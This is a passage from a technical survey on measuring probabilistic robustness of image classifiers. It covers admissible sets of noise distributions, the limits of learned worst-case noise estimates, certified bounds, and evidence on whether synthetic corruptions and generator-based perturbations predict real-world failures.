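The two seasons and their mixtures are a small admissible set, but a tester can also find the minimum exactly for some larger sets. Suppose a test has several levels of severity, and the tester assumes only that harsher levels are no more common than milder ones. Every distribution that fits this assumption is a mixture of uniform distributions over the mildest level, the two mildest, the three mildest, and so on. If accuracy falls with severity, the uniform distribution over all the levels gives the lowest score, so the plain average that many benchmarks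 report is the minimum over this set.

The ranking of networks can change with the set of deployment distributions considered admissible. In CNS-Bench, the benchmark of generated images by Dünkel and colleagues, ConvNeXt averages 89% accuracy over the six scales and VMamba averages 88%. ConvNeXt therefore has the higher minimum accuracy if harsher scales are never more common than milder ones. If any distribution over the scales is possible, the minimum is the accuracy at the harshest scale, where VMamba leads by 80% to 79%. These leads are too small to settle which network is better.

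A set can also contain unrealistic distributions. Thams and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. One common approach takes the worst-affected 20% of cases, which in this example leads to a world where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues instead choose a specific mechanism, such as how often doctors order tests, and limit how far it can change.

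The same idea works for severity. Starting from a uniform density, a tester could allow every density proportional to e^(δs) with δ between −2 and 2. Full severity is about 7.4 times as common as zero severity when δ is 2, and the reverse is true when δ is −2. Over this set, classifier A's PR ranges from 0.61 to 0.79. Classifier B, which is right 75% of the time at every severity, stays at 0.75. The tester can therefore guarantee a higher PR for B, although A would do better in mild conditions.

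### A learned distribution of pixel noise

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define a minimum of this kind for pixel noise. For an image x with label y, their measure is

NPPR(x, y) = inf P[f(x + ε) = y], over all noise distributions ω in the admissible set,

where ε is noise drawn from ω, and every distribution in the set stays inside a norm ball. The infimum (inf) is the minimum, or the value that scores can approach if no distribution reaches it exactly. The measure is "non-parametric" because its definition does not assume a formula for the noise.

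Nobody can check every distribution, so Wang and colleagues search among Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted combinations of K normal distributions:

- A small network reads the classifier's internal features for the image, and in some versions its label. It outputs the weights, means and covariances of the mixture.
- The program draws a short code from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, and limits each value to the norm ball.
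- Training adjusts the small network to reduce the classifier's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier itself does not change.
- After 50 passes through the training images, the program draws new noise for the test images and counts correct answers.

The table gives results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, covering only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

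| Perturbation | Still correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Laplace noise | 95.1% |
| Learned mixture, K = 7 | 76.3% |
| PGD attack, three steps | 3.1% |
| AutoAttack, a stronger group of attacks | 0.0% |

The failure rate is 2.8% under uniform noise and 23.7% under the learned mixture. The three standard distributions change each pixel independently, while the learned noise changes neighboring pixels together.

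### Why 76.3% is not a lower bound

Apart from a small sampling error, the 76.3% is an *upper* bound on the minimum PR over all admissible distributions, because the search returns the PR of one distribution, which may not be the worst. Wang and colleagues present their measure as an answer to "how robust can the model be at least?", but answering that requires the true minimum. They acknowledge in an appendix that restricting the search to mixtures of K parts can leave the result above the true minimum. Incomplete training can raise it further.

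The paper's own results show that the search misses worse distributions. The table gives scores for the same network and radius at K = 7, with the step that enlarges a short code and with a mixture trained directly on pixel values.

| What the noise can depend on | Enlarged code | Direct pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| Label | 64.9% | 36.9% |
| Image | 84.2% | 69.0% |
| Image and label | 76.3% | 51.8% |

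Letting the noise depend on the image cannot raise the minimum, because noise that does not depend on the image is still allowed. Wang and colleagues prove this, but their estimate of the minimum rises from 73.3% to 84.2% when they allow this dependence. The second figure must therefore be at least about 11 points above the true minimum for image-dependent noise. The headline figure of 76.3% is also above the true minimum, since noise that depends only on the label gives 64.9%. The paper's conclusion that stronger dependence "consistently" gives lower estimates does not fit these results.

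The mixtures trained directly on pixels lower the score much further, to as little as 36.9%. Wang and colleagues left them out of the main experiments because training was unstable and would take too much computation for large images. A tester could exclude such rough noise from the admissible set on principle. But this would also exclude independent pixel noise, so the proof that the minimum is no higher than PR under uniform noise would no longer apply.

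Longer training also lowers the estimate. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the estimate from a three-part mixture fell from 39% after 100 training passes to 25% after 500.

Comparisons between networks are uncertain for the same reason. In the main results, ResNet50 scores 86.8%, more than ten points above ResNet18. But when the small network used features from ResNet18 to attack ResNet50, ResNet50's score fell to 80.1%, so more than half of its lead came from a weaker search.

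If the admissible set includes point masses, which are distributions that always produce the same perturbation, a perfect search would find one that fools the classifier. Wang and colleagues prove that the measure then equals adversarial robustness, which is 0.0% for this ResNet18 under AutoAttack.

Excluding only point masses would not help much. If all the perturbations in some tiny region fool the classifier, a continuous distribution confined to that region also gives a PR of zero. The minimum PR differs usefully from adversarial robustness only if the tester limits how concentrated a distribution can be.

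Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* when they trained networks against worst-case noise distributions. They added a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Wang and colleagues' training objective has no such reward, so their result depends on how narrow and damaging a distribution the search finds. The result is good evidence that some noise in the ball is much more harmful than uniform noise, but an assessor can't use it to determine how low PR could fall.

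### Admissible sets for transformations and latent codes

Even the exact minimum would apply only inside the norm ball. Wang and colleagues also tested motion blur at its lowest severity. ResNet50 stayed correct on 76.5% of the images it originally got right, compared with a score of 86.8% under the learned noise.

For a transformation, the tester has to choose a range of parameters over which the label stays true, and decide whether the distribution can differ from image to image. With several parameters, the set must also specify which combinations can occur together. Finally, it needs a limit on concentration. One simple limit is a cap c on how many times denser an admissible distribution can be than a reference distribution p. If the failure probability under p is F, then for every distribution in the set,

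PR ≥ 1 − cF.

This is a true lower bound, and it requires no search. For example, if 3,000 draws from p produce no errors, F is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence, so with c = 10, PR is at least 99% under every admissible distribution.

A cap of 10 leaves plenty of freedom when there are few parameters. If p is uniform over the angles of a tilted camera, the set includes distributions that use only a tenth of the range. The same cap allows almost no change to the distribution of pixel noise, because narrowing the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values by 1% multiplies the density by about 25 trillion. In a 500-dimensional latent space, the same narrowing multiplies the density by about 150. Generators with few latent dimensions, such as the two to eight that Robey and colleagues used, are therefore better suited to this kind of bound. For a learned perturbation set, the codes of real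 changes could supply the reference distribution.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, searched for a worst-case distribution over a camera's six physical parameters (three angles and three coordinates). They used a neural network to model each object from pictures taken from many sides, so that they could render it from new viewpoints. The distribution is a Gaussian mixture confined to fixed ranges for all six parameters, and they trained it to increase both classification errors and its own entropy.

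A ResNet-50 classified 85.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 9.0% of views from the learned mixtures. Some of that gap may come from comparing photographs with computer renderings. In a separate test that used only renderings, random search made a ResNet-50 misclassify 64% of the time, compared with 92% for both a single normal distribution and a mixture of five. The mixture had much higher entropy than the single distribution, equivalent to being about five times as wide in each of the six parameters, which suggests that the failures are not confined to a few unusual angles.

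These results are still upper bounds on the minimum, because they come from a search. The entropy reward is also hard to interpret as a limit on real cameras. Ruan and colleagues set its weight to 0.01, but a tester cannot determine from that weight which distributions of camera positions the set contains. One of the angles covers a full circle, so the mixture can concentrate on views that photographers rarely choose.

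Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a lower bound for an entire admissible set. Before classifying an image, their model applies a random change, such as a color shift, with parameters drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As in Li and colleagues' smoothing, an earlier color shift of θ only moves the center of that normal distribution by θ. The chance of a correct answer then changes by at most the total variation distance between the original and the moved distribution, which is erf(θ / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function. This formula rises ever more slowly as θ grows, so applying it to the average shift ε gives a limit that is valid for the whole collection of images:

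accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before − erf(ε / (2√2 σ)).

Suppose the randomized model is right on 85% of the original images, and conditions at the site shift them by an average of σ/5. The model is then right on at least 77% of the shifted images, regardless of which images shift most. To use this bound, the tester needs only an upper limit on the average shift, which is much easier to estimate than a full distribution.

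The bound applies only to the randomized model, so whoever deploys the classifier has to include the random changes. It also requires that making two changes in a row has the same effect as making one change by the sum of their amounts. Kumar and colleagues define their changes in color, hue, brightness and saturation so that this holds, but it does not hold exactly for rotations.

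## Do these neighborhoods match real variation better than norm-ball noise?

Researchers usually justify corruptions, transformations and generators by calling them more realistic than noise in a norm ball, but the evidence differs across four meanings of "realistic". These neighborhoods clearly contain more of the changes that cameras record, but they also contain more faulty images. Nobody has shown that, in general, changes occur as often in these neighborhoods as they do in reality. Robustness scores measured on them predict performance on real photographs for only some conditions.

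| Claim | Usual test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The neighborhood includes real variants | Reconstruction error | Faulty images, and small but important details |
| It excludes unreal ones | Human judgment | Real variants that are absent |
| Variants occur at the right frequencies | Distance between image collections, such as FID | Differences between the reference collection and the place of use |
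| The score predicts performance on real shifted images | Correlation across classifiers | The effect of accuracy on clean images |

### Missing images and faulty images

To test inclusion, a tester needs a real photograph x̃ of the same scene under a changed condition. The reconstruction error is the distance from x̃ to the closest image in the neighborhood:

min ‖T(x, t) − x̃‖, over all permitted t.

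Small norm balls do not contain the images produced by most natural changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that norm-bounded perturbations cannot model changes in lighting, weather or rotation. A large enough ball would include these changes, but it would also include images of every other class, so reconstruction error alone favors neighborhoods that are too big. With a normalizing flow, for example, every image has a code, so whether a neighborhood includes an image depends entirely on the radius.

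An image can also have a low average error while missing an important detail. If a brake light covers two by two pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, removing it changes at most 12 of 3,072 values, for a mean squared error of at most 0.004. That is less than the error of 0.005 for a well-chosen code in Wong and Kolter's learned set.

To check exclusion, testers can ask people whether an image could be a photograph or whether it still shows its class, and the answers may differ. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people mistook 24% of the generated images for photographs and 27% of the real photographs for generated images. Guessing would have produced error rates of about 50%.

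PR depends more on whether the label is still correct. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) had five people vote on whether unperturbed BigGAN images showed the intended class. In a typical test, the majority rejected 53 of 192 images. Norm-ball noise keeps the label correct much more reliably, since a perturbation of 8/255 almost never hides the object.

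### Frequencies

Zhao interprets PR as a long-run frequency, but it is a frequency among the inputs the tester draws. It describes a camera's images only if the tester's distribution matches the camera's. Wang and colleagues list sensor vibration among the disturbances their measure is meant for, but vibration blurs and shifts a picture, which can take it far outside the norm ball they search.

FID compares two collections through the features that a neural network computes for each image. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it equals

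(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

The full version does the same with many features and their correlations. Suppose the single feature measures fog. A collection in which half the images have no fog and half have dense fog can have the same mean and spread as one in which most images have moderate fog. The one-feature FID would then be zero, even though the fog levels occur at very different frequencies in the two collections.

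In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured an FID of about 40 between ImageNet-C and LAION, a very large collection of web images, and about 70 between their own deliberately artificial distortions and LAION. Standard corruptions therefore look more like web images than the artificial distortions do. But ImageNet and LAION also show different subjects, so the FID of 40 doesn't measure the realism of the corruptions alone. Similarity to web images also doesn't show that the corruptions match the conditions in which a particular camera will operate.

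Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, build the right frequencies into the noise itself. They train a separate generator for each class, with standard normal codes, and change a code l to

l' = (l + εδ) / √(1 + ε²),

where δ is also standard normal. The numerator has variance 1 + ε² in each dimension, so dividing by the square root brings the variance back to 1. Taken over the whole class, the perturbed codes have exactly the same distribution as the original ones. Adding noise without this division would produce too many extreme codes, which often give faulty images.

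Since l' has the same distribution as l, the average PR over a class equals the classifier's accuracy on the generator's ordinary images, whatever the value of ε. Average PR weighted by population frequencies therefore adds nothing to ordinary accuracy. PR for a single image can still be informative. One classifier misclassified a reconstructed portrait but classified 82.5% of its variants correctly at ε = 0.5, while a classifier trained on noisy images scored 92.0%.

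The frequencies in this method measure how common differences between people are, so a tester can't tell from them how often one person's face will appear in shadow.

### Early tests of prediction

A good classifier tends to do well on both corrupted images and new photographs. The two scores can therefore correlate even if the corruptions look nothing like real changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed this effect in a study of 204 ImageNet classifiers. They fitted a curve β to ordinary networks, which gives the accuracy to expect on a new test set from accuracy on the standard one. *Effective robustness* is what a network achieves beyond that:

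ρ(f) = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the standard set).

If networks with 80% accuracy on the standard test set usually score 68% on the new one, a network that scores 80% on the standard set and 70% on the new one has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

Their main comparison used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness to norm-ball attacks. Robustness to corruptions was the slightly better predictor, but neither was of much use.

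This was a hard test because standard accuracy explained almost all the variation among ordinary networks on ImageNetV2, leaving very little else to predict. Among the accurate networks that Taori and colleagues single out, the largest gain beyond what standard accuracy predicted was 2.1 points. ImageNetV2 also doesn't isolate conditions such as fog, so the result doesn't show whether performance in simulated fog predicts performance in real fog. Some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted differences between datasets better than others, but training on them gave no substantial effective robustness.

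In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a better choice of corruptions would help. They say two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a network robust to the other. They used this overlap to sort 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs and lighting changes, then built thousands of small benchmarks. Across 21 networks, they correlated the drop in accuracy on each benchmark with the drop on five collections of real or drawn images.

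Benchmarks with three corruptions from each of the six groups had an average correlation of 0.748, compared with 0.702 for the better of two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Drawing evenly from the groups also helped. In benchmarks of twelve corruptions, the average correlation was 0.740 with two from each group and 0.680 with the most uneven mixtures. On ImageNetV2, however, both existing benchmarks did better than the new ones.

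These differences are small for 21 networks, since a single correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. The correlations are also much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, probably because Laugros and colleagues don't subtract the expected accuracy. They state that the networks had comparable clean accuracies, but the networks range from a ResNet-18 to a very large network with extra training data, and such networks usually differ by more than ten percentage points in ImageNet accuracy.

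### Corruptions that resemble the training images

Developers train many robust networks on randomly altered images, a method called augmentation. Benchmark rules forbid training on the test corruptions themselves, but an augmentation can closely resemble one. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something close to motion blur.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how closely training augmentations resemble test corruptions. They described each augmentation or corruption by the average change it causes in a network's features. Their *minimal sample distance* is the distance from a corruption's average to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They used only the closest sample because a few similar training images are enough to keep error low. In one test, error on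 impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, the rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 standard corruptions.

They then chose ten new corruptions that were as unlike ImageNet-C as possible but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives error rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
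|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lowers error by almost nine points on ImageNet-C but by only one on the new corruptions. It beats AutoAugment on ImageNet-C but does worse than AutoAugment on the new corruptions. For five robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation, the improvement did not consistently shrink on the new corruptions.

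A high PR score over a set of corruptions may therefore not carry over to real changes that look different from those corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the same effect could also explain why early studies disagreed about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions helps on real images, since they used different corruptions and photographs, but they didn't test this on real images.

### Tests on newer networks

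Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared simulated and real conditions using networks trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every pixel of a street scene. They tested the networks on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how closely the networks' scores on the two sets correlated.

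| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that corruptions are a reliable substitute on average, though not for every condition. The average is less convincing than it looks, because they correlate raw scores without Taori and colleagues' correction for clean accuracy, and a generally better network would do well on both sets. Simulated frost, which lays a picture of ice over the image, also predicts performance in real fog much better than simulated fog does. Frost doesn't obviously look like fog, so a high correlation is weak evidence of realism. The low figure for night is unsurprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

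Networks trained on web images have already seen blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so Li, Klein and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer shows how these networks cope with unfamiliar images. Their replacement uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures. The standard deviation of accuracy across nine web-trained networks was about 27 points on this set, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. The best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

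A network trained on foggy photographs may fail less often in fog, and a PR estimate should count that improvement because it measures how often the network fails. Because *LAION-C* is less realistic, it is a better test of how networks handle unfamiliar images but a worse estimate of how often they will fail on a particular camera.

Some modern corruptions are edits that people actually make to their photographs, such as JPEG compression and contrast adjustment. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edits, including these two. The models turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as classification. Liu and colleagues found that the models were generally not robust, and that their robustness scores could predict how much the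 edits harmed those tasks. These edits are real variation, but the result doesn't extend to changes in the scene itself.

Rankings on corruptions and on real shifts still differ in recent work. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers trained from scratch, fine-tuned from an existing model, or trained to imitate one. The methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. On ImageNet-C, the fine-tuned network scored 75.5%, the one trained from scratch 72.2%, and three trained to imitate an existing model about 71%. This is only weak evidence, because the first two methods had one network each. The length of training also mattered as much as the method, since one imitating network's score rose from 64.5% to 70.7% when it completed its training schedule.

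### Latent robustness and pixel robustness

The choice of neighborhood would matter little if norm-ball robustness measured the same property as robustness to natural changes. Buzhinsky and colleagues tested whether it does, using five small classifiers on each of three datasets. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that caused an error, once in pixel values and once in the latent code. The table shows the results for recognizing gender in celebrity portraits. Lengths are averages, scaled by the square root of the number of dimensions, and the latent search uses ε = 1.

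| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in pixel noise | Smallest pixel change | Smallest latent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass only | 95.0% | 82.7% | 0.0037 | 0.0757 |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0907 |
| With augmentation | 96.5% | 48.2% | 0.0033 | 0.0845 |
| With noise | 96.8% | 95.9% | 0.0143 | 0.0837 |
| With noise and augmentation | 94.7% | 94.0% | 0.0135 | 0.0739 |

Training with noise made the smallest harmful pixel change about 3.5 times as large, but made the smallest harmful latent change slightly smaller. Across the five classifiers, latent robustness had a correlation of about 0.99 with clean accuracy. Buzhinsky and colleagues found no positive association between pixel and latent robustness on the portraits or on photographs of bedrooms and churches, but the two did correlate on handwritten digits.

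The comparison covers only five small classifiers per dataset, each with about 300,000 adjustable weights. The generator also affects the result. At ε = 0.5, about half of the harmful portraits contained visible artifacts. Quality was better at ε = 1, where the search starts from a code closer to the average face. The latent lengths measure the worst case, so they don't show how PR would rank the classifiers. Still, a score for pixel noise would have predicted latent robustness poorly here.

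Dunn and colleagues found that it matters whether a change is coarse or fine. They perturbed the numbers inside BigGAN as it generated an image. Changes in the early layers alter coarse features such as an object's shape, and changes in the late layers alter fine ones such as texture. They increased the perturbation until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label, then had people check that the image still showed its original class. The table gives the average perturbation size needed to produce the wrong label, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

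| Network | Clean accuracy | First six layers | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet | 85.2% | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 57.9% | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 55.5% | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Training against pixel attacks made ResNet50 much more robust to fine and medium changes but much less robust to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a network to ignore texture, so it depends more on coarse features. Lower accuracy may also contribute to the weakness to coarse changes. The adversarially trained networks lose about 20 points of accuracy on clean images, and in Buzhinsky and colleagues' tests, less accurate classifiers were easier to fool in latent space.

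### What pixel noise does predict

Norm-ball noise has a precise link to adversarial robustness. Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is at distance d from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the classifier fails on 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that neural networks follow this formula fairly closely. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and a search found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph, the predicted distance was 0.246 and the search found an error at 0.189. A tester can therefore roughly estimate adversarial distance by counting errors in noise, provided the noise is strong enough to cause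 some. The count also helps detect false claims of robustness. Several published defenses that were later found only to obstruct the search for attacks also failed to improve robustness to Gaussian noise.

Training with noise also helps against some natural-looking corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that it raised an ImageNet network's accuracy from 42.8% to 51.8% on pixelated images and from 56.2% to 63.6% on JPEG-compressed images. But accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under contrast changes. Fog and contrast changes alter large areas of an image smoothly, so these losses are consistent with Dunn and colleagues' results for coarse features.

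Taori and colleagues found that norm-ball robustness was the best synthetic predictor of robustness to one kind of real variation, the small changes between neighboring video frames. They scored each network on the worst of about 20 neighboring frames, which look nearly identical to a person. Adversarial training made networks more consistent but less accurate overall. Adversarially trained networks exceeded the accuracy expected of them by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another, but their actual accuracy on the worst frames was 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of the same kind of network without adversarial training.

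Noise is also easy to reproduce. A tester can specify it with a distribution, a strength and a clipping rule, while a latent neighborhood requires the generator's weights, the method for finding codes and any filter. But even a standard corruption can change with how the images are stored. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network scored 57% on the strongest Gaussian noise when they added it in memory, but 10% on the published JPEG files of the same corruption, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

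### No comparison with failures in use

No published study appears to compute PR for the same classifiers over both a norm ball and a natural neighborhood, then check both results against failures counted in use. The studies above use other datasets instead of field records, and most measure average accuracy or worst cases rather than PR for individual images. Stammel and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real X-ray scanners comes close to such a study for one condition. Dünkel and colleagues' comparison with OOD-CV could not separate the effect of weather from other differences between images.

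Such a study could test many classifiers without deploying each one. An operator could record images from one camera, label a random sample, and run the classifiers on it afterwards. The researchers would then compare how well each kind of PR predicts the error rates, with clean accuracy as the baseline. Until someone does this, the claim that natural neighborhoods give better estimates of field reliability rests on plausibility and indirect evidence.

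### Gaps in the generator's training data

The main objection to learned neighborhoods is that a generator reproduces the gaps in its training data, as in Yuan and colleagues' example of a generator trained only on faces with closed eyes. If the classifier was trained on the same data, as in Dunn and colleagues' study, where BigGAN and the classifiers all used ImageNet, the test leaves out the images on which the classifier is most likely to fail.

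Generators also lose some of the variety present in their training data. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that GANs often fail to learn some kinds of variation, and doubt that changes inside a generator can represent every change that matters. Buzhinsky and colleagues' results may reflect this. All five of their classifiers for bedrooms and churches were more accurate on generated images than on real ones, even though many generated images had visible flaws. The noise-trained classifier's error rate was 6.5% on real images and 2.5% on generated ones. That difference is too large to be chance alone, even with only 600 real test images. The likely reason is that the generator produces too few unusual rooms and buildings.

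Paired real photographs provide the best test of whether a generator covers real variation. A tester can hold some pairs out of training and measure how closely the generator reproduces them, as Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property requires. This works only for conditions that someone has photographed. People who check the generated images can reject faulty ones, but they can't see from those images what the generator has missed.

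Using several generators helps if they miss different conditions. Suppose each of three generators has a 20% chance of missing a given condition. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%, but if the generators all learned from the same web images, it could be as high as 20%. A tester therefore gains more from a generator with different training data than from another architecture trained on the same data. Simulated corruptions can cover some of the conditions that every generator misses, because a formula can add fog to an image even if no training photograph contains fog.
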